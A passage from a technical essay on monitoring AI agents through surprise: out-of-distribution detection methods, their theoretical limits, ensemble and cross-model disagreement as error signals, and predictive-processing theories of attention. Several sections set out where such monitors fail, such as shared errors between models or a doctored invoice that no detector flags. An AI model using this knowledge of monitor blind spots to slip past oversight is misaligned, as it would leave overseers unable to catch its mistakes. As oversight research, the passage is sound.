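An image whose every value is 1 passes the test, because its squared length is exactly 3,072 and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is therefore zero. But the mean of the 3,072 values in a random sample has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so a mean of 1 is about 55 standard deviations from the expected mean of zero. A person would see a blank picture where there should be static. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a five-dimensional vector. In a Gaussian space, the test uses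 only the input's length, so it ignores anything else that might be odd about the input.

The results on real images were also mixed. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images, every batch of ten, and about 1% of familiar batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in more categories, even when each batch held 150 images. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same spread of surprisal as clothing, so the test hardly ever flagged them. When Nalisnick's team trained Glow on faces, CIFAR photographs had an average surprisal closer to the training average than new faces did.

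Large batches also help only if the unfamiliar inputs arrive together. An agent that receives one strange invoice among fifty ordinary ones has to judge that invoice individually.

### Subtracting the surprisal that any similar input would have

A different approach is to estimate how much of an input's surprisal comes from irrelevant features and subtract it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for identifying bacteria from short pieces of DNA. An estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria nobody has identified yet, so a classifier in this field constantly receives inputs from outside its training classes.

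"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" found that a DNA sequence's likelihood depended heavily on the share of its letters that were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to which one the sequence came from. In pictures of clothing and digits, likelihood depended on the share of black background, with a correlation of 0.85. The paper's method therefore treats each input as a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently, and tries to cancel the background's effect on the score.

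The procedure uses two models of the same design. One learns from the familiar data. The other learns from corrupted copies, in which each letter or pixel typically has a 10% to 20% chance of being replaced at random. The corruption destroys specific patterns, such as the outline of a shirt, but leaves the overall statistics largely intact. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

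where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model of the corrupted data, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution disappears. A black corner, for example, has low surprisal under both models and adds almost nothing to the score.

In 2019 this method raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting digits with a model trained on images of clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. For DNA the gain was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. The DNA test is probably the better guide to deployment. Its familiar data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and its unfamiliar data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016, many of them related to the familiar ones. Classes that were genetically more distant from the familiar ones were easier to detect. Ren's team chose the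 corruption rate using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they report that simulated data can be used instead.

The method's results depend heavily on the type of corruption used to train the background model. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on celebrity faces at nine levels of brightness. With a background model trained on blurred images, the AUROC was 0.941 for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness and 0.004 for faces at 1.8 times normal. With random pixel replacement instead, it was 0.010 for the darkest faces and 0.870 for the brightest. At normal brightness, both versions did worse than guessing. Ren's team had used a PixelCNN, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to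 them, but it's hard to trust a detector whose ranking reverses when the images get brighter.

Serrà and colleagues avoid training a background model by using an ordinary file compressor. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image and both terms are in bits per dimension. Suppose a simple unfamiliar image has a surprisal of 2.4 bits and compresses to 1.5, while a familiar photograph has a surprisal of 3.5 bits and compresses to 4.5. The scores are 0.9 and −1.0, so the unfamiliar image now ranks higher. A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so this is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor in place of the background model.

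Serrà's team also tried a single-image version of the typicality test, which allows a direct comparison. The AUROCs below are for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Surprisal | Distance from average surprisal | Surprisal minus compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
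| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The correction helps most when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones. It helps least with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10 and show some of the same kinds of things. With a PixelCNN in place of Glow, the corrected score's AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535. The result can also depend on the compressor. When a Glow trained on clothing was tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

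### Why a ratio is the right form

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, provides a good theoretical reason to use a ratio. If unfamiliar inputs come from a known distribution $q$, ranking inputs by $p(x)/q(x)$ gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Plain surprisal, which detects random static well, is the special case in which $q$ is the same everywhere, so using it amounts to expecting unfamiliar images to look like static.

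The ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the scale used to record the data. A reversible change of scale divides $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

But nobody knows $q$. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is a principled method rather than a patch, and that its published versions use different proxies for the unfamiliar distribution. In Ren's method the proxy is corrupted training data, and in Serrà's it is whatever a general-purpose compressor encodes compactly.

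Zhang and colleagues point out that, on this view, an inaccurate model can be a better detector than a perfect model of the familiar data when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ describes the familiar inputs poorly, but its likelihood ranks inputs optimally. Making the world model more accurate therefore doesn't guarantee better detection.

### Training on chosen outliers

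Outlier exposure makes the choice of $q$ explicit, because developers collect examples of unfamiliar inputs and train the model to find them surprising. For a density model, a suitable training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; m + \log p_\theta(x') - \log p_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a familiar input and $x'$ an outlier. The first term is the usual one. The second adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, whenever the outlier's surprisal doesn't exceed the familiar input's by at least a margin $m$.

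Early results depended strongly on the kind of model. In figures Serrà and colleagues collected from the 2019 literature, a density model trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.758 on house numbers and 0.685 on CIFAR-100, while a classifier trained with outliers reached 0.984 and 0.933.

Outlier exposure assumes that a model trained to reject the chosen outliers will also reject others. Choi and colleagues call this assumption questionable, since a training set can't represent every possible unfamiliar image. It failed when Kirichenko's team trained flows to lower the likelihood of house numbers, because the flows still gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. For an agent, outlier exposure seems most useful against problems that developers can already list, such as a failed camera or a known type of fraudulent email. Detecting those problems is useful, but it doesn't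 require a surprise-based signal.

### Measuring surprise over learned features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood isn't inherently flawed and that the obstacle is computing it on raw pixels. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted slightly to the left, can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, while pictures of unrelated things with similar colours can be close together. This fits the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that flows mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels.

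Their procedure begins with an encoder, a network that someone has already trained to turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $z$, called features. They run the familiar images through it and train a diffusion model on the features alone. To score a new image, they compute its features and follow the diffusion model's equations as these carry the features step by step to a point $z(1)$ in a simple noise distribution, $p_1$. The log-density is

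$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f_\theta(z(t), t)\,dt$$

where $f_\theta$ describes the movement and the integral adds up how much it stretches or compresses space along the way. An image whose features have a low density counts as unfamiliar. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the detector then scores 1,500 feature lists per second, which is fast enough for most agents.

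Ding's team first confirmed that a diffusion model of CIFAR-10 pixels shows the usual reversal for house numbers. When the model used features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of pixels, the order was mostly correct. Their main test used ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and four unfamiliar collections, which were varied photographs (OpenImage-O), textures, plants and animals (iNaturalist), and a set chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet (ImageNet-O). The table gives the average AUROC over the four. For comparison, it includes a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance from the most similar familiar images and doesn't use density.

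| Encoder | How it was trained | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | With labels, on ImageNet-21K | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | Without labels, on LVD-142M | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | Without labels, on ImageNet-1K | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | With labels, on ImageNet-21K | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE | Without labels, on ImageNet-1K | 0.638 | 0.666 |

When the diffusion model also used the ViT classifier's predicted label, the average rose to 0.964, slightly ahead of the best competing method at 0.962. These results are strong for a benchmark much harder than telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, but they are not yet good enough for a usable alarm. With the ViT features and no labels, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 23% of the other. At that setting, an agent would raise at least 50 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary steps.

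The table also suggests that the encoder matters more than the choice of score. Changing the encoder moves the average by up to 0.31, while replacing likelihood with nearest neighbours moves it by 0.065 at most. DINO and MAE are a useful comparison because they have the same network design, number of features and training images, but different training tasks. MAE learns to fill in missing patches of an image, whereas DINO learns to describe different crops of the same image in the same way. The old problem returns with MAE features. On iNaturalist, likelihood over these features had an AUROC of 0.414, so plants and animals from outside the training data tended to look more normal than familiar images did. This may be because filling in patches, much like predicting pixels from their neighbours, rewards attention to local detail.

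### What must the encoder already represent?

The method works only if the encoder represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If it gives two images the same features, no score computed from those features can distinguish them. This requirement is easy to overlook when the encoder was trained on a far wider range of images than the detector. ImageNet-21K has roughly 21,000 categories, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and LVD-142M contains 142 million images. Many test images that are unfamiliar to the diffusion model probably show kinds of things that were in the encoder's training data.

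Ding's team showed the dependence in a medical test, using images of healthy tissue as the familiar data and images of tumours as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology images, but 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. The detector never trained on tumours in either case, but the pathology encoder had presumably learned from many of them.

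So the repair moves the problem to an earlier stage of training, where someone still has to make sure that the encoder's data and task cover the distinctions that will matter later. Labels don't guarantee this either. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* notes that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane. The requirement may be easier to meet for agents built on large pretrained models, which have learned from such a vast range of material that what is new to the agent's job will often be familiar to the model.

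Features are also useful for oversight because they can directly indicate where a model is likely to make mistakes. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. These included errors on ordinary test images, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss.

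### Limits that apply to every detector

Zhang and colleagues proved that every score computed from a single input fails against some unfamiliar distribution. Their theorem covers all these repairs, because each one turns an input into a single number. When many different inputs share the same number, the mix of inputs can change without changing how the numbers are distributed.

Such changes can be ordinary. Suppose a server normally sends 1,024 different messages, all equally likely, and a fault makes it send one of them over and over. Each message has a surprisal of 10 bits both before and after the fault, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A person would notice the fault within seconds because they would look at more than one message.

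A separate line of work asks when a detector can learn to do well from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call OOD detection learnable if some training procedure $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $S$ is a set of $n$ familiar training examples, $R_D$ is the expected loss from mistakes in deployment, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available detectors. With enough familiar data, the procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector. The same guarantee $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every combination $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

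If those combinations include every possible one, the task isn't learnable for any non-trivial set of detectors, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose a sensor's familiar readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If 10% of the readings in deployment are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything up to 1 and is wrong 5% of the time. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects everything above 0.5 and is also wrong 5% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector can't learn which rule to use from any amount of them.

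Detection can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, which may contain unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones missing from the training set. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images with 3,072 values of 256 levels each, so the guarantee has little practical meaning. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere and that different settings need different algorithms.

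Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that a lack of overlap still isn't enough under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case without a fixed limit, but that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from all the familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject everything else. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the familiar region.

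It may need an enormous amount of data to do so. With ten measurements that each range from 0 to 1, a grid of cells 0.1 wide has ten billion cells, and an image encoder produces hundreds of features. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such a space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark datasets have convenient properties of this kind. The guaranteed distance is harder to defend for a deployed agent, because a fraudulent invoice can match a genuine one except for a few digits of the bank account.

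### What each repair assumes about the novelty to come

| Repair | Assumption about unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| Typicality test | Their surprisal differs from the familiar average, in either direction. |
| Background model | They share general statistics with the familiar data but lack its specific patterns. |
| Compressed size | Relative to the trained model, a general-purpose compressor handles them better than it handles familiar inputs. |
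| Outlier exposure | They resemble the examples that developers collected. |
| Likelihood over features | They differ from familiar inputs in ways that the encoder represents. |
| Distance rule | They lie at least a known distance from everything familiar. |

The changed bank account violates most of these assumptions. The invoice has normal surprisal and compresses like any other, and its general statistics and specific patterns match those of the genuine supplier. Outlier exposure would help if developers had thought of this fraud. Likelihood over features would help if the encoder represented whether the account belongs to the supplier, and not only whether the account number is valid. This last option seems the most promising, because a model that has learned a lot about payments could represent this even if nobody had planned for the fraud. Developers would have to test each model for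 this, since AUROC on photographs doesn't measure it.

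## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal what one model misses?

A single model can be wrong with full confidence, and its output may contain no sign of the mistake. If the models in an ensemble, all trained for the same task, give different answers, at least one must be wrong, and a person should perhaps review the case. The method depends on the models making different mistakes, because an error they all share produces no disagreement.

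### How developers train a deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the standard recipe. They train several networks of the same design, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. An older method, bagging, gives each member a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse in their experiments.

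Many different networks can fit the same training data. Where training examples are sparse, their predictions depend more on their random initialization, so they should disagree more there. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that developers have to check whether this holds in each application, because measuring disagreement doesn't involve comparing new inputs directly with the training inputs.

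Lakshminarayanan's team trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added members, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose on the letters, as it should for unfamiliar inputs. But the members agreed most on the letter I, though it was also new to them, because they had all learned to classify a vertical stroke as a 1.

### Total uncertainty and disagreement

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction has two parts:

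$$H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)\Big] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(y \mid x)\big] + I(y; m \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, much like the spread of predicted next states in a control agent's ensemble.

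Suppose an agent has to pay or hold an invoice and consults an ensemble of two models. The entropies below are in bits.

| First model (pay/hold) | Second model (pay/hold) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, both models find the decision evenly balanced, so uncertainty is high but they don't disagree. In the second, each model is fairly sure of a different answer, and disagreement makes up just over half of the total entropy. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both rows. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate the two parts separately, notes that one should be uncertain in both cases. An alarm based on total entropy would go off in both, but one based on disagreement would go off only in the second.

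The third row shows the dangerous case. If the company has already paid this invoice, both models are wrong, but their scores are the same as for an ordinary phone bill that they correctly approve. No threshold on either part of the entropy can separate the two cases.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use an identity that shows how one-sided the evidence from disagreement is. Let $B(p)$ be the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which runs from 0 to 2. Then

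$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(p_m) = B(\bar{p}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert p_m - \bar{p}\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction and the last term is the members' variance. Since $B(\bar{p})$ can't be negative, the members' average error is at least as large as their variance. High variance therefore guarantees error, but low variance doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the second row of the table, the variance is 0.32 and the average error 0.82. In the third, if the right decision was to hold, the variance is zero and the average error is 1.96, close to the maximum.

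### Why members make the same mistake

The most basic cause is shared data. If the training set contained no invoices that the company had already paid, every member may learn to judge an invoice by its supplier and amount, and starting from different random weights won't supply the missing examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that randomness in training contributes more to epistemic uncertainty than randomness in which data were sampled, and that ensembles capture the training part well. But both kinds of randomness concern data from the same source, so neither covers a type of case that the source never produced.

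A shared architecture can also make members too similar. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process connected points, such as road sensors. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They kept agreeing under covariate shift even as their errors grew. The ensemble lowered the average surprisal of the correct answers by less than 3%.

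Shared pretraining is probably the biggest problem for ensembles of current agents, since developers can often afford to fine-tune several copies of a large model but can rarely afford to pretrain several. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same loss basin, a connected region of similar solutions, and so lack the diversity an ensemble needs. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) found that image ensembles sharing one backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, detected unfamiliar inputs poorly. No member can use a difference between inputs that the shared features leave out, and likelihood over features has the same limit.

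Disagreement also tends to shrink as models grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each ensemble member were an average of 100 independent submodels, the variance between members would be a hundredth of the variance between submodels. Kirsch observed this drop in disagreement in explicit ensembles of ensembles and in wider networks, and recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large vision models into diverse parts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still lists as an open question whether anyone can counteract the drop in large language models without using a full ensemble.

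### Does disagreement add to one model's uncertainty?

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They compared familiar test images with shifted ones, which showed the same classes but came from other collections or had corruptions such as blur or fog. The members' predictions varied more on the shifted images, consistent with the usual account.

They then compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain on average. The difference in variance shrank to a few percentage points at most or lost statistical significance. The extra disagreement on shifted images had accompanied extra uncertainty within each member, which a single network's output could have shown. A larger single network also matched the ensembles' benefits. The shifted images contained no new classes, so this result doesn't settle how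 ensembles respond to new kinds of object.

### Uncertain, unusual or new

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that neither uncertainty scores nor feature distances measure whether an input came from a different distribution. An uncertainty score measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and a feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal representation of the input is.

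Familiar inputs can be hard to label. A photograph of a desk may contain several ImageNet categories, and when Li's team used uncertainty scores to separate such images from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. An unfamiliar input also doesn't always lower a network's confidence. One small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

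The feature score they studied most is Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the training average scaled by the spread of the training data:

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu_c)$$

Here $z$ contains the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. With a single feature, $D$ is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If that average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives $D = 9$. $D$ amounts to a simple form of likelihood over features.

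Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. Training five such networks wouldn't require one either, although the networks might happen to disagree about some of the dogs.

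Li's team distinguished two causes of failure in an experiment on larger networks. They took features from four ImageNet classifiers and used them to train an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no such examples. On the harder image sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly, so some of the necessary information was missing from the features or hard to extract. The team calls the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features.

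The other cause was irrelevant features. When the team used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions of variation the Mahalanobis score should keep, the score's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on images, documents and text. Classifiers trained with labelled unfamiliar examples had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched them. The gap was sometimes small. When memos were the unfamiliar documents, a detector without labels scored 0.911 and a classifier with them scored 0.985. The same detector had scored 0.326 in an earlier version of the test because the training documents included memos, so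 a very low AUROC may be due to a flaw in the test rather than the detector.

### What more data and larger models change

Li and colleagues also argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty can't, in principle, solve the problem. With unlimited familiar data, a model's parameters would no longer be uncertain, so disagreement would vanish, yet new kinds of input would still exist. They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Gaussian to approximate the uncertainty in its last-layer weights. As they added training data, that uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching that of a single model.

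This test is less decisive for deep ensembles than it may seem. A last layer has so few weights that ample data can determine all of them, and therefore its predictions for every possible input. For a whole network, even unlimited familiar images would determine only the predictions on familiar images, so ensemble members could still disagree on other inputs. Results on graph networks and large vision models suggest that they often disagree less than one would hope.

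Larger models miss fewer unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a small network's confidence score missed 83% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, a difficult unfamiliar set. The largest model tested, ViT-G/14 with DINOv2 pretraining, missed 56%. Even with that model's features, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95. In a broader comparison of 54 models, some of the best on ImageNet-OOD were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so they may have done better because they had trained on similar images.

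### The case for ensembles

If a monitor's job is to catch errors, as Guérin and colleagues argued, it shouldn't be judged by how well it detects novelty. An ensemble may disagree about a familiar but difficult invoice that a perfect novelty detector would let through. Li's critique shows that disagreement isn't a test of novelty, but it could still be a useful test of error.

Ensembles are also easy to build. They need no examples of unfamiliar inputs and hardly any change to normal training, and the members can run in parallel. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they are widely regarded as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation. They usually improve predictions too. In Lakshminarayanan's test on ImageNet, five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. But the compute they need grows with the number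 of members. Five small models that predict a robot's motion may need little compute, but *Asymmetric Duos* calls training or running several large pretrained models potentially prohibitive.

### Second opinions on language models

Sampling several answers to the same question from one language model and measuring how much they differ takes less compute than training an ensemble. This estimates the entropy of that model's output distribution, which corresponds to the average member entropy in an ensemble. The score is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

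*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's repeated answers with answers from other developers' models. Its disagreement score is the average similarity among the model's own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most self-consistent, the wrong answers, which repeated sampling misses, had clearly higher disagreement scores than the right ones.

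The study compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, so both methods used the same number of answers. Adding disagreement between models to the model's own inconsistency raised the average AUROC for detecting errors by 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents and by 0.13 on translation. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, and 0.58 is weak. The combined score also worked poorly on summaries, where many different answers are acceptable. That could be a serious limitation for agents, which can often complete a task in several ways.

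Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use surprise more directly by calculating a second model's perplexity over the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The advantage depends on which models are paired. For one pair of similarly accurate models on trivia questions, the second model's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while the first model's entropy had 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share.

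Letting the second model answer independently can work much better. On school mathematics problems, checking whether the two final answers matched gave an average AUROC of 0.90, against 0.62 for perplexity. Part of this gain is unsurprising because, in the pairs compared, the second model was more accurate. This method also takes more compute, since the second model has to write out a solution.

### How often do language models share errors?

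*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Such agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

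Comparing two models' answers catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on 0.33% of questions, and the comparison would miss about 3% of either model's errors. If instead both are wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 3% of questions, and the comparison misses 30% of either model's errors.

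Random choice is a lenient baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers coincided on the same question. Shared errors among their 38 models still exceeded chance. To find more independent models, they also measured how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together after accounting for character frequencies. On ten separate benchmarks, excess shared failure was 48% lower for the most different pairs than for the most similar. The correlation was modest, at −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a better alarm.

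Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, and the best single model was wrong on 9.5%. All of the models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one other model had the right answer for about 83% of the best model's errors. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have caught those errors, but it would also have raised a false alarm whenever a weaker model was wrong and the best one was right.

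A second model from another developer would probably catch more of an agent's mistakes than several fine-tuned copies of the agent's own model. The second model should choose its action before the two choices are compared, and it may also need different information. Without access to the payment records, two excellent models could both approve a duplicate invoice, and adding more models might not help.

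## What do predictive-processing theories say surprise does for attention?

The methods described so far use surprise or disagreement as a reason to look more closely, but people ignore most of the unexpected things around them, such as a stranger's cough or the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, offers an explanation. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its prediction errors to revise its picture of the world, giving more weight to errors in signals it expects to be reliable.

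### Predictions and errors

Sensory input usually has more than one possible cause. The same image on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physiologist, proposed that people unconsciously infer the causes of what they sense, and predictive processing builds on his idea.

Ransom and Fazelpour (2020), in *The Many Faces of Attention*, illustrate the theory with a cat on a mat. The brain's model has many levels, with a high level predicting a cat on a mat and lower levels predicting details such as the texture of the fur and the colour of the mat. At each level, the brain compares the prediction from above with the signal from below, and only the difference, the prediction error, travels upward. If the mat is blue and the brain predicted red, the error causes the level above to revise its prediction. The process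 repeats until the remaining error is small, and the final prediction is what the person sees.

In the traditional account of vision, neurons detect increasingly complex features and pass them upward. Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* that in predictive processing, the signals travelling down represent the world and those travelling up correct the representation. Each level therefore needs two kinds of neuron, one for predictions and one for errors. Such an error contains more information than a surprise score because it indicates how the input differed from the prediction as well as by how much.

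The most ambitious version of the theory, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, holds that everything the brain does serves to reduce surprisal. The brain can't calculate surprisal exactly, because that would require adding up the probability of the input under every possible cause. Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, set out the quantity that the brain supposedly minimizes instead, called free energy:

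$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid e)\big) - \log_2 p(e)$$

Here $e$ is the sensory input, $h$ a possible cause, and $q$ the brain's current beliefs about the cause. The first term measures how far those beliefs are from the correct ones, and the last term is the surprisal of the input. The first term can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. If an input has a surprisal of 2 bits and the beliefs are off by 0.5 bits, free energy is 2.5 bits. Better inference can remove only the 0.5. The organism can reduce the rest only by improving its model or acting so that it receives different input.

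### Weighting errors by precision

A prediction error can mean that the prediction was wrong or that the signal was noisy. Ransom and Fazelpour compare listening to a friend in a deserted café with listening at a loud party. At the party, a word that doesn't fit the story may well be a mishearing, so it shouldn't change the listener's understanding of the story much. The brain therefore also has to predict how noisy each signal will be. Precision, the inverse of the signal's expected variance, determines how much an error counts.

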